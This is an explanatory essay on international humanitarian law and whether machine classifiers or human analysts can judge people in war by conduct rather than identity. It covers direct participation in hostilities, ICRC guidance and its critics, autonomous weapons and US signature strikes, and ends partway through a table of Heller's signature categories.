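# Whether Machine Classifiers Can Distinguish People in War by Conduct Rather Than Identity

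## What an attacker must tell apart, and what a classifier does

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to separate the people they may target from those they may not, a rule known as distinction. Armed forces now use software for parts of this task. Much of that software relies on classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a picture of a man on a road, to a category, such as "armed" or "unarmed". Whether a classifier can sort people by what they are doing, rather than by their sex, their clothes or the people they are with, depends partly on how such programs learn and partly on which facts the law treats as decisive.

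Two men are walking along a dirt road in a country at war, each with an automatic rifle over his shoulder. One is a fighter in an armed group, on his way to join his unit. The other is a herder guarding his cattle. The Saudi Gazette reported that cowherds in South Sudan now carry automatic rifles instead of spears, and *Weapons Compass* (Florquin, Lipott and Wairagu, 2019) describes Turkana, Dodoth and Toposa herders trading AK-pattern rifles across the borders of Kenya, Uganda and South Sudan to protect their animals. From above, the two men may look alike, and for the moment they are doing the same thing, but the law lets an attacker target only the fighter.

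### Whom an attacker may target

The basic rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 48, each side must always distinguish civilians from combatants and direct its operations only at military objectives. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories. When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Firing on troops is the clearest example of direct participation, but lawyers disagree about its limits.

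The Protocol governs wars between states, in which an attacker may target members of the enemy's armed forces other than medical personnel and chaplains, inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. A second Protocol repeats the rule on civilians in the same words for wars with armed groups, where attackers may target the state's soldiers, the group's fighters, and civilians while they are taking a direct part. Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, counts 174 states that have ratified the first Protocol and 169 that have ratified the second. The United States has ratified neither, though it accepts many of their provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

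Under the law of war, whether a civilian may be attacked depends on his conduct, while a soldier may be attacked because he belongs to a hostile force. People often miss this difference and say that the law judges a person by conduct. *Who Counts as a Combatant*, an explainer on Military.com, comes close to this when it says that lawful targeting depends on facts about a person's function and conduct at the time of the attack. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), combatants remain lawful targets while they sleep, play games or stand in line for a meal. The manual reproduces a card of instructions that the 101st Airborne Division used in Iraq in 2003. On that card, the instruction for an unarmed enemy soldier who does nothing but stare is to shoot, because he belongs to a hostile force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) usually reads the law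 more restrictively than the US government does, but it agrees about regular troops. Its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which does not bind states, says that members of regular forces are not civilians "regardless of their individual conduct".

Even so, a soldier can regain protection by what he does or by what happens to him. Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight: a person who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left unable to defend himself, provided that he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. A machine that recognised enemy soldiers perfectly would therefore still need to recognise when they had regained protection, since a soldier who surrenders is still wearing the same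 uniform. In the ICRC's interpretation, a soldier also becomes a civilian again when he leaves active duty and returns to civilian life.

Members of armed groups fall between soldiers and civilians, and the ICRC disagrees with the United States and Israel about which of them an attacker may target. The ICRC counts as members only those with a continuous combat function, a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians, as do people who buy, smuggle or maintain weapons outside specific operations. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker may target every member, as Schmitt sets out. *Who Counts as a Combatant* says the US manual uses the ICRC's test, but Schmitt lists that test as one of the main points on which the two differ. The Department of Defense reasons that a member shares the group's hostile intent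 and that the group can give him a combat role at any time. The ICRC answers, in effect, that affiliation may rest on clan, family or forced recruitment, and that such criteria invite error and abuse.

Membership is hard to establish under both positions. Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group* points out that members of armed groups often blend into the population, wear no uniform and perform functions with no counterpart in a state's army. The ICRC's test requires knowledge of a lasting role, which a few minutes of video will rarely supply. The US manual accepts more indirect signs, including the use of safehouses, travel along a group's clandestine routes, and travel with its members in remote places. A herder who happens to share a road with fighters could show the last of these. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* quotes wording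 the department added that year, which requires US commanders to presume that a person is a civilian when no information points to membership. The decision is harder when they have a little information, because this presumption does not settle it.

Harmless behaviour may do little to protect someone once an attacker has decided that he belongs to an enemy group. On 3 May 2023, an armed US drone in northwest Syria tracked Lotfi Hassan Misto as he tended his animals, then killed him with a Hellfire missile. Commanders had been confident that they were attacking a terrorist, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *US forces thought they killed a terrorist in Syria* (2024). An American investigation concluded that they had misidentified their intended al-Qaeda target and killed a civilian; relatives and neighbours described him as a farmer who raised sheep, chickens and cattle, according to ABC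 News' *US airstrike targeting al-Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer*. If he had been the intended target, tending sheep would not have made him immune from attack. The commanders were wrong about who he was, and even a perfect record of what he did that morning could only have cast doubt on their identification, not disproved it.

### Status, conduct and identity proxies

Status is a person's legal category, such as civilian or member of the armed forces. Conduct is what the person does at a given time, such as firing, carrying ammunition to the front or laying down a rifle. An identity proxy is a trait or association used in place of status or conduct, such as being a man of fighting age, wearing certain clothes or phoning certain people.

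A uniform is often good legal evidence, even though it is only clothing. Armies issue uniforms to mark their members, and Article 44(3) obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. The ICRC accepts that uniforms, distinctive signs or certain weapons may openly express a combat function. In a war between uniformed armies, a machine that matches clothing to an enemy uniform therefore does much of what the law requires. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons against their legal critics, argues that machines can already do this. Inferring a person's legal position from a visible cue is sound when two conditions are met. Membership must determine that position, and the cue must be one that members carry and civilians mostly do not. Fighting age fails the second condition everywhere. A rifle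 meets it in some countries but not among the herders of South Sudan, and the same article concedes that in civil wars and failed states civilians and fighters may look the same and carry the same arms. Even a genuine uniform does not prove that its wearer may be attacked, because medics and chaplains also belong to the armed forces.

Proxies can also make a person seem harmless. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, gave an example in the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team was lying on an Afghan mountaintop near the Pakistani border when a girl of five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked a long, slow loop around them. The soldiers later realised that she had been reporting on them by radio, and Taliban fighters soon arrived. Her age, sex and goats all suggested that she was harmless, even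 though her conduct was scouting for the enemy.

Scharre concluded that the law would have allowed his team to shoot her, though nobody suggested it and he thinks it would have been wrong. His reason was that a person's actions determine combatant status. Under the Protocol, it would be more exact to say that she remained a civilian but could lose a civilian's protection while she was scouting. Scharre added that a machine built to comply with the law would have killed her. That does not follow, because distinction sets out whom an attacker may target and never requires anyone to fire. But the story shows that judging people by conduct instead of appearance would not always spare more of them.

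### How a classifier reaches an answer

To train a classifier, developers collect examples, say ten thousand still images of people from drone video, and somebody labels each one with the answer the program should learn to reproduce, 1 for "fighter" or 0 for "civilian". The program converts each image into features, which are numbers that describe it. Engineers used to choose the features by hand. A neural network learns them from the pixels during training, and they may not correspond to anything a person would name. The program then weighs the features against one another to produce a score.

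An invented example with two features is enough to show the arithmetic. Let *r* be 1 if the image shows a rifle and 0 if not, and let *a* be 1 if it shows livestock. Suppose that training has arrived at these weights:

*z* = −3 + 4*r* − 2*a*,  score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The second formula converts any value of *z* into a score between 0 and 1. For the fighter on the road, *r* is 1 and *a* is 0, so *z* is 1 and the score is 0.73. The herder has a rifle and cattle, so *z* is −1 and his score is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags the fighter and not the herder. Both answers are correct, but neither is based on the man's conduct. The fighter's score would drop to 0.27 if he drove a few goats ahead of him, and the herder's would rise to 0.73 if he walked home without his cattle.

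The weights start at arbitrary values and are corrected repeatedly. For each training image, the program computes a score and then a penalty that grows with the gap between the score and the label. A common choice is −ln(score) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − score) when it is 0. If a fighter is labeled 1, a score of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31, and a score of 0.27 gives a penalty of 1.31. The training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The penalty depends only on the score and the label, so a given score for a fighter gets the same penalty whether the program based it on him aiming at someone or on the absence of cows in the picture.

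Developers then try the program on a held-out test set, images kept back from training, to see whether what it learned carries over to new cases. Suppose the set contains 500 fighters and 500 civilians. At a threshold of 0.5, the program flags 450 of the fighters and 50 of the civilians, so it is right 90% of the time. At 0.9, it flags 300 fighters and 5 civilians. Its accuracy falls to just under 80%, but it wrongly flags a tenth as many civilians. Somebody has to choose between those thresholds, and accuracy alone is a poor guide.

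Accuracy tests measure how often a classifier agrees with the labels people gave the images. If those people marked every armed man near a front line as a fighter, 90% accuracy means the program agrees with them nine times in ten. It doesn't show how many of those men belonged to an armed group, or how many had a combat function in it.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The same score can be used in an autonomous weapon system or a decision-support system. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all use some version of this definition, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, and it covers machines navies have had for decades, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A decision-support system proposes or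 ranks targets for people to decide on and does not itself apply force.

Scharre's talk for the Carnegie Council helps to draw the boundary by comparing two weapons that attack radars. A pilot who fires an ordinary anti-radar missile already has a particular radar in view, and the missile homes in on it. The operator of Israel's Harpy drone only needs to suspect that there are radars somewhere in the area, because the drone can search across hundreds of kilometres for up to two and a half hours and attack what it finds. Its target profile, the pattern of sensor data that it treats as a target, is a radar signal. Most autonomous weapons in use or under development are also designed to destroy equipment, so the case of the two men arises only for those that select people. In such a weapon, comparing 0.73 with a threshold is the last step before it fires, whereas in a decision-support system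 the 0.73 goes to an analyst, who at least has the chance to look for the goats.

The law binds people, so neither kind of machine can break it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* bases its main argument on this point. It argues that distinction governs attacks, which humans make, and that an attacker may lawfully use a weapon that predictably misidentifies some civilians. Its example is an enemy command centre in a city with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone that recognises combat dress reliably and weapons less reliably would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. One might object that the drone singles those civilians out, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. The article replies that the attacker is aiming at the command centre in both cases,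 and that the law would require the drone because it is the less harmful means.

The reply has some force when the target is a building that is itself a military objective. It is harder to apply on the road, where there is no building and the attack has a lawful object only if the man with the rifle is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities. The decision to attack then depends entirely on how he is classified. Humans, admittedly, set a low standard for this. The research organisation CNA (2018) found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one instance, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

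For a machine to do better by attending to conduct, it would first have to recognise acts, for example by telling a man who aims a rifle from a man who only carries one. Developers would also have to make it rely on those acts even when dress, place or company would predict the label equally well, as the livestock did in the invented example. Even a machine that did both would help only to the extent that visible acts settle the legal category. On the Afghan mountaintop, the visible act was a child walking in a circle with her goats, and the radio made it scouting.

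## The legal test for civilians who take part in hostilities

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, for example by radioing soldiers' position to fighters preparing an attack. No treaty says exactly which acts count. The Additional Protocols use the phrase "direct part in hostilities" without defining it, and for decades states and courts explained it with examples. *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2010) collects several. The British military manual counts civilians who man an anti-aircraft gun but excludes those who work in munitions factories or drive military transport vehicles. In its 2008 Strugar judgment, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal listed transporting weapons close to combat and passing on military information for immediate use as direct participation. It listed transporting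 arms and munitions, and gathering and transmitting military information, as indirect. Under these lists, a man photographed loading rifles onto a pickup could be participating directly or indirectly.

To find criteria behind the examples, the ICRC held five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. According to Schmitt, who took part, they agreed quickly that sabotaging supply lines was direct participation and that working in a canteen was not. They disagreed about a civilian who drives an ammunition truck in a combat zone. Some thought an attacker could target him in the truck or away from it, and others thought he kept full civilian protection. Some experts wanted to judge people by their intent to harm the enemy, but others objected that soldiers in combat could hardly discern intent. Another proposed criterion was closeness to the front line, which would have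 been much easier to observe, but modern weapons let people attack from far behind the line.

The ICRC published its *Interpretive Guidance*, written by its legal adviser Nils Melzer, in 2009. Under it, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only through a specific act that meets three requirements: a threshold of harm, direct causation, and a "belligerent nexus", or link to the fight between the parties. In *International humanitarian law and the targeting of non-state intelligence personnel and objects*, Schmitt (2020) says the project behind it failed because the experts could not agree on key issues and the ICRC had to publish the text as its own position. He adds that international lawyers generally accept the three requirements but openly disagree about how to apply them.

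### Threshold of harm

An act reaches the threshold if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity. Military harm need not be large or violent. The ICRC counts clearing the enemy's mines, wiretapping its high command, and guarding captured soldiers so that their own side cannot free them as such harm. Its experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where soldiers were sheltering to tell the attackers where they were. The harm only has to be likely, so planting a bomb that fails to explode still counts.

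An act that does no military harm can also reach the threshold, but only if it is likely to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects from direct attack. Sniping at civilians qualifies, but refusing to act as an informant does not, and neither does cutting off a town's water unless it also affects the military.

Outsiders can observe more of the harm requirement than of the other two, since explosions and gunfire are visible. But a roadblock's effect depends on whether troops need the road. Schmitt considers the ICRC's treatment of harm generally sound but too narrow, partly because it counts only damage to one side and leaves out acts that benefit the other.

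### Direct causation

Almost everyone in a country at war contributes to the fighting, if only by growing food or paying taxes. If any contribution counted as direct participation, few civilians would keep their protection from attack. The ICRC therefore requires that the act bring about the harm "in one causal step". It excludes acts that only build up or maintain a party's capacity to fight, such as financing the party, designing and producing weapons, or giving recruits general training.

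How badly the fighters need a civilian's contribution does not determine whether he takes a direct part in hostilities. A person who supplies an army with food does not take a direct part, although the army cannot fight without it. One of several lookouts at an ambush does, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. An act can also lead to harm through an unbroken chain of events without counting as direct participation. In the ICRC's example, people who assemble and store a homemade bomb in a workshop do not directly cause the eventual deaths, but those who plant and detonate it do.

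Taken alone, the one-step rule would exclude most of the people involved in a modern attack. A drone strike may need a pilot, a commander, someone to mark the target, and others to collect data and relay orders. Few of them cause the harm by themselves. The ICRC counts them all as direct participants because an act also qualifies if it is an integral part of "a concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that directly causes harm.

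The same reasoning applies to ammunition trucks. A civilian who delivers ammunition to an active firing position at the front line is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities. One who drives it from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the conflict zone, is not. The truck is a lawful target on both journeys, so either driver may die in an attack on it. The driver at the front may himself be targeted, but an attacker who strikes the truck on the road to the port must count the driver's probable death as a civilian loss and weigh it against the military advantage. Both drivers perform the same physical actions, and the legal difference depends on where the load is going and how soon somebody will fire it. Many real deliveries, such as one to a depot behind the lines, fall between these two examples.

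The ICRC treats closeness in time and place only as an indication that a person caused harm directly. A man who lays a mine causes the harm directly even if he is far away when it explodes. Bringing food to soldiers while they are firing is still only an indirect cause of the harm they do.

Whether civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities sometimes depends on the attacker's equipment. The experts heard of a woman who shielded two fighters with her billowing robe while they shot from behind her. The ICRC says that civilians who deliberately form a physical obstacle like this may be taking a direct part. But civilians who stand around a building that the enemy can bomb from the air usually obstruct nothing physically. They only make the attack harder to justify, so they keep their protection. The same crowd in the same place could therefore keep or lose its protection depending on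 whether aircraft or infantry are coming. Specialists have had trouble with this distinction. In an exchange on Just Security, the law professor Ryan Goodman wrote that the ICRC regards all voluntary human shields as direct participants, and Haque replied in *Letter to the Editor* that it does not include those who are merely present.

### Belligerent nexus

The third requirement is that the act be "specifically designed" to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. Large groups of refugees who block a road remain protected even if they stop an army from reaching a strategic area. If civilians block the same road to delay government troops while insurgents withdraw, the ICRC considers the requirement met. A thief who steals military equipment for his own use does not meet it, even though the army loses as much equipment as it would to a saboteur.

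The ICRC says that civilians who defend themselves with necessary and proportionate force against looting, rape or murder by marauding soldiers are not taking part in hostilities. Suppose a herder fires his automatic rifle at soldiers who have come to loot his cattle. Anyone who saw only the moment when he fired would see a man in civilian clothes shooting at troops, which is the standard example of direct participation.

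The ICRC judges this purpose by the design of the act or operation, not by the person's motives or state of mind. Its experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers making split-second decisions cannot reliably determine why somebody is acting. Under this test, civilians whom a party forces to fight can lose protection, and so can children. The ICRC makes an exception for people who are not acting in any meaningful sense, such as a driver who does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb.

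The attacker must ask whether the conduct, in its circumstances, can reasonably be perceived as designed to help one party by harming another. The ICRC says the answer must rest on objectively verifiable facts, and that in doubt the attacker must presume the civilian is protected. Soldiers therefore do not have to know what a civilian is thinking, but they still have to judge the purpose of an operation when they can see only parts of it. Inferring the plan from movement is hard for both people and machines, and an observer outside the cab could not tell whether the driver knows about the bomb.

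### When participation begins and ends

Civilians lose protection only "for such time" as they take part in hostilities, so an attacker has to know when the act started and whether it is over. The ICRC counts preparation as taking part if it is for a specific hostile act. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack counts, even if the aircraft will not leave until the next day and the crew will choose the target only in flight. Carrying bombs from a factory to an airfield and onto an aircraft does not count if the aircraft is taking them to another storehouse for unspecified future use.

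The ICRC counts preparing weapons "with a view to the execution of a specific hostile act" as direct participation, which complicates the contrast between making a bomb and planting one. Under that wording, a man who builds a bomb for tomorrow's attack on a particular convoy probably takes a direct part in hostilities, while one who builds an identical bomb to stockpile does not. The experts disagreed about bomb-making by armed groups. Some thought that, unlike work in an arms factory, it could go beyond building capacity and become preparation for a particular operation.

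Travel to and from the act also counts as participation. Deployment begins when the person sets out on a specific operation. The return ends once he has separated himself from the operation, for example by hiding his weapon and going back to other activities. A few experts feared that including the return would invite unnecessary killing.

Suppose a farmer who belongs to no armed group, but sympathises with one, plants a roadside bomb on Monday night and another on Thursday night. Each time, he leaves home with the bomb at ten, buries it at eleven, and has put away his shovel and gone to bed by one. On the ICRC's reading, an attacker may target him during those three hours on each night. On Tuesday he is protected from attack again, and soldiers who come for him must follow the rules of policing or individual self-defence.

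Lawyers call this the revolving door. The ICRC describes it as "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law, because it prevents attacks on civilians who pose no military threat at the time. The ICRC also doubts that anyone could apply the alternative, which would require soldiers to establish that a man now hoeing a field had repeatedly attacked them and intended to do so again. It expects that soldiers acting on such guesses would kill many people by mistake.

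### Continuous combat function

If the farmer plants bombs as his regular job for an armed group that is a party to the conflict, he has a continuous combat function. The ICRC applies this term to preparing and commanding hostile acts as well as carrying them out. He is then no longer a civilian, and an attacker may target him between bombings as well. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped for such a role can have the function before his first attack. A member loses the function by leaving the group for good or by moving permanently to other work, such as administration. A commander who puts aside his weapons and uniform to visit relatives is still a lawful target.

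The ICRC adopted this rule partly out of fairness to regular armies. If members of armed groups regained protection after every attack, they could farm by day and fight by night, while their uniformed opponents could be attacked at any time. The ICRC warned that the disadvantaged side would lose confidence in the law and start to ignore it.

An attacker may recognise a continuous combat function from a uniform, certain weapons, or "conclusive behaviour". The ICRC's example of such behaviour is a person repeatedly taking a direct part in hostilities for a group, in circumstances that indicate a continuing role. Conduct here is evidence of the person's function. Once that evidence is sufficient, the person may be attacked whatever they are doing, unless they have surrendered or are incapacitated. This makes the function similar to a soldier's status, although the proof is a pattern of acts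 rather than an enlistment record.

The ICRC's position contains some tension. It says that soldiers cannot reliably know whether a civilian outside any organised group has fought repeatedly and means to fight again, yet an attacker who infers a combat function from behaviour needs similar knowledge, plus proof of a tie to such a group. The ICRC records a partly practical answer from the experts. Troops who respond to an ambush usually lack intelligence about individuals and must go by what people are doing, so they would generally limit their response to the duration of the hostile acts. Troops could attack a person at another time only in an operation that starts from solid intelligence about his role.

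### The objections of 2010

Four participants in the project published critiques together in 2010, in the *New York University Journal of International Law and Politics*. Schmitt examined the three requirements and argued that applying the harm requirement strictly would exclude conduct that any reasonable assessment should include, and would exaggerate humanitarian concerns at the expense of military necessity. According to Saito, Godsoe and Phan's *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), he also argued that "one causal step" is underspecified even for traditional cases, and that acts may qualify if they are operationally essential to other people's attacks. This test would cover more of the people who supply and prepare an attack, and would require an observer to know how much the attack depended on them.

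Kenneth Watkin, a Canadian military lawyer, argued in *Opportunity Lost* that the ICRC's approach to organised armed groups treats the two sides unequally. The enemy may attack a state's supply troops and other military support staff at almost any time, but the ICRC would protect people who do similar work for an armed group until they commit a specific hostile act. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), which compares the ICRC's approach with the Pentagon's, makes the same criticism.

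In *And for Such Time As*, Bill Boothby, a Royal Air Force lawyer, wrote that he thought the ICRC had defined the period of participation too narrowly, both around each act and, for people who participate repeatedly, between acts. W. Hays Parks, a longtime Pentagon lawyer, attacked the part of the Guidance on how much force an attacker may use in *No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect*. Parks had taken up the subject early because of the US military's growing use of civilian contractors, according to the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*.

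In the passage that Parks criticized, the ICRC says that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary in the circumstances. Its example is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who uses a mobile phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. But if the restaurant is in an area that his enemies firmly control, they may be able to arrest him without additional risk. Some experts held that the law permits killing only when capture is impossible, while others held that it imposes no duty to capture. Neither group claimed that soldiers must take additional risks to spare an enemy, or that they may lawfully kill him when there is manifestly no need.

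Melzer replied to all four in the same volume, in *Keeping the Balance between Military Necessity and Humanity*. The ICRC had already addressed equal treatment in the text he was defending. It compares an armed group's support workers with the contractors and civilian employees who accompany a state's army, and treats both as protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. The comparison is fair for a cook the group hires but weaker for one who lives under its orders, because a soldier who cooks for a state's army is a lawful target.

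The ICRC's point that tests of mere affiliation invite error is a better argument. A test of what a person does for the group requires better information. Watkin's position would treat the two sides more equally, but it would allow more use of identity proxies.

### The United States and Israel

The United States judges direct participation case by case. The Navy's 2007 handbook, which Schmitt quotes, lists examples such as taking up arms and says that lookouts, guards and military intelligence agents may also qualify. It tells combatants to make an honest determination based on the person's "behavior, location, attire, and other information available at the time". It gives no criteria for doing so and doesn't say how much weight behavior should have relative to the other factors.

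A US military commission had time to weigh the evidence in 2007 when it considered whether Salim Hamdan had taken a direct part in hostilities by driving a vehicle containing two surface-to-air missiles. Schmitt recounts that the commission found he had, noting that he was driving towards a battle already under way, that he had delivered munitions to Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters before, and that only the US-led coalition had aircraft for the missiles to hit. A camera above the road could have recorded his direction and perhaps his cargo, but the commission also needed to know his history and who was flying aircraft to establish what the missiles were for.

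The Israeli Supreme Court took a different approach in its Targeted Killings judgment of December 2006. It held that members of independent Palestinian armed groups were legally civilians, so they could be targeted only for taking a direct part in hostilities. But it interpreted participation broadly. Someone who has made such a group his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts, with short rests between them, loses protection during the rests too, because each rest, in words the ICRC quotes, "is nothing other than preparation for the next hostility". The court's test was therefore still based on conduct, but it produced much the same result as a rule based on membership. The court also held that soldiers may not attack a civilian who is taking part if they can use less harmful means, and the ICRC cites the judgment in support of the passage that Parks rejected.

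Several common acts change category between these views:

- **Resting between attacks.** The farmer who plants bombs on his own is protected on Tuesday under the ICRC's reading. The Defense Department's manual rejects the revolving door, so he could be a target. The Israeli court would want to know whether he had joined an organisation.
- **Building a bomb.** The ICRC asks whether the maker has a specific attack in view. The US manual counts assembly close in time or place to the bomb's use.
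- **Gathering intelligence.** The Israeli court includes anyone who collects intelligence on the army, even on matters beyond the hostilities. The ICRC includes the gathering of intelligence only for a specific operation.
- **Servicing weapons.** The court includes people who service fighters' weapons at any distance from the battlefield. The ICRC excludes maintenance outside specific military operations.
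- **Raising money for an armed group.** The ICRC and the Israeli court treat this as indirect participation. The United States does not need to ask if the fundraiser is a member, because it regards all members as targets.

Under the ICRC's reading and the Israeli court's, a civilian who drives ammunition to the place where fighters will use it may be attacked. The British manual, read literally, would protect him, because it does not count civilians who drive military transport vehicles as taking a direct part in hostilities. Two people could therefore agree about everything a flawless video shows and still disagree about whether the law permits an attack.

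### A cyber operation that observation cannot classify

Saito and colleagues describe a case in which even lawyers who accept the ICRC's test may be unable to decide whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. They imagine three civilians attacking Russian military computer systems on Ukraine's behalf. The first uses a chatbot to help write a script that floods a target with traffic, then launches it himself. The second runs an AI agent that proposes each step of a break-in and waits for his approval. The third sets up a team of AI agents, tells them to find and exploit weaknesses in a military logistics provider's network, starts them and walks away. Over hours or days, the agents choose the weaknesses, write the code and carry out the attack.

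Saito and colleagues conclude that the first two civilians take a direct part in hostilities and the third does not, because his act is many steps from the harm. A person who lays a mine has also left by the time it explodes, but he fixed in advance what would set it off, whereas here the system makes the decisive choices after the civilian has gone. They argue that the integral-part rule does not cover him because no other people's acts could complete the operation, and because the operation has no concrete content when he starts the system. That puts him in the same category as a weapons researcher, a result they regard as contrary to the purpose of the rule. They add that there is nothing from which to measure "for such time", since no human act continues while the attack runs.

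Part of this argument is open to challenge. The ICRC counts loading bombs for an attack as direct participation even when the crew will select the target in flight, so an operation can apparently be concrete before anyone has settled its details. But the crew still makes that later choice, and the Guidance leaves a gap for cases like the third scenario, where no person does.

The third civilian is hard to identify by observation, whoever is right about the law. Saito and colleagues say that no observable feature separates him from someone merely building capacity. Each acts at the start, and automated or intervening processes then lead to the harm. A camera in the room would show a person typing. His instructions to the system would reveal more, and they propose that companies hosting AI agents log how much of an operation the user specified at launch, on a five-level scale. They concede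 that hacktivists can run such systems on their own machines, where no company keeps a log, and can split up their instructions to disguise them.

In less exotic cases, a camera and an intercept, meaning a recorded call or message, can each supply part of what the test requires.

| Part of the test | What a camera could show | What an intercept could show | What may stay unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
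| Threshold of harm | Gunfire, digging at a roadside, a blocked road | Someone passing troops' positions to attackers | Whether the troops need the road, or the attackers can use the information |
| Direct causation | A truck, its direction, its load if uncovered | The destination, or orders linking the delivery to an attack | Whether the load is for a specific operation or for general stock |
| Belligerent nexus | A crowd in the road, a man firing at soldiers | An agreement to delay one side's troops | Whether the man is defending himself, or a driver knows what he is carrying |
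| Beginning and end | A person setting out with a device, or hiding a weapon afterwards | The planned time of an attack | Whether a bomb in a workshop is for a particular attack, or a man walking home has finished |
| Continuous combat function | A uniform, or repeated attacks if the camera can follow one person | Orders, assignments, reports to a commander | Whether the role is lasting, and whether he has since left it |

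## Signature strikes and the reading of behaviour by human analysts

In a signature strike, an attacker kills unidentified people because their behaviour or circumstances match a pattern it associates with militants. The United States has carried out many such strikes with drones, above all in Pakistan. Human analysts did most of the interpreting, working from the kind of evidence a classifier would receive.

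In a strike on a named person, which officials call a personality strike, they put someone on a list and then try to find him. They did this with Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda propagandist killed by a drone in Yemen in 2011. In a signature strike, officials first find people by drone, and analysts then decide from their behaviour whether they are lawful targets. The law allows this order because the principle of distinction does not require soldiers to know the names of the people they shoot at, and they rarely do. A pattern of behaviour could in principle show that someone belongs to the enemy's forces or is taking a direct part in hostilities.

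### From surveillance to approval

Drones film a house, a road or a camp, sometimes for weeks, and analysts assemble a "pattern of life", a record of who comes and goes, when, and with whom. Geographical Imaginations (2012), a blog by the geographer Derek Gregory, mentions algorithms that help by separating individual people's tracks. The analysts then compare the pattern with behaviour they already treat as a sign of militancy, such as loading explosives into a vehicle.

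*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) describes how American drone strikes in general proceed from there. Analysts argue for the target's value, and an intelligence officer checks the location and presents the case to a commander. The drone's crew can influence the judgment because they have watched the target for so long. Software estimates the harm to bystanders, based on the munition, the terrain and how many people usually pass through. A lawyer checks the evidence against the rules of engagement, and the expected civilian deaths against a limit set by policy. Someone with the authority then approves or refuses the strike.

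The later checks depend heavily on the first judgment. If analysts wrongly judge four men in a courtyard to be militants, the estimate of civilian deaths will exclude them, and a lawyer who sees only the analysts' summary will have little reason to count them as civilians.

### Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia

The government kept its signatures secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from remarks officials made to reporters, often anonymously. ProPublica collected these remarks. In 2008, officials described convoys that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run. Later examples from Pakistan included a compound where unknown people were assembling a car bomb, large groups of armed men, and "consorting with known militants". Officials joked that the CIA mistook "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp.

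Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers. This suggests that most strikes were not aimed at people on a list, but doesn't prove it, because an attacker may also know a junior fighter's name. The article also cites a US official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes had. That counts in favour of signature strikes, but judging the method also requires knowing how many other people they killed.

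President Obama approved signature strikes in Yemen in April 2012, according to Common Dreams (2012). Officials said the rules there were stricter and required signs of an al-Qaeda leader or of a plot against Americans, but experts told ProPublica that some strikes seemed aimed at local militants. In *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States*, relatives of two Yemeni men alleged that a drone crew was following three unidentified men because of a suspicious pattern in their metadata, and fired after the two men joined them. The courts dismissed the case without testing the allegation.

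In March 2016, the US military bombed Raso Camp in Somalia, about 120 miles north of Mogadishu. MPR News' *Pentagon* (2016) reports that US forces had watched the camp for several weeks and concluded that training was ending and an attack was about to begin. They estimated that as many as 200 fighters had been there. Being at a military camp is much better evidence of membership in an armed group than being among armed men on a road, because few civilians have a reason to train at a camp.

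### Heller's fourteen signatures

*One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), by the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, is the fullest legal analysis of the strikes. It identifies fourteen reported signatures and assesses each strike on two conditions, both of which are necessary for it to be lawful. The behaviour, if it really occurred, must make the person a lawful target, and the attacker must have enough evidence that this person was doing it. Heller sorted the signatures on the first condition roughly as follows.

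| Heller's view | Reported signatures | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Planning attacks, transporting weapons, handling explosives, an al-Qaeda compound, an al-Qaeda training camp | They describe hostile acts or military objectives |
| Depends on the facts | Armed men travelling towards the fighting, running a training camp, training to join al-Qaeda, "facilitating" terrorism, rest areas | The phrase covers both lawful and unlawful targets |
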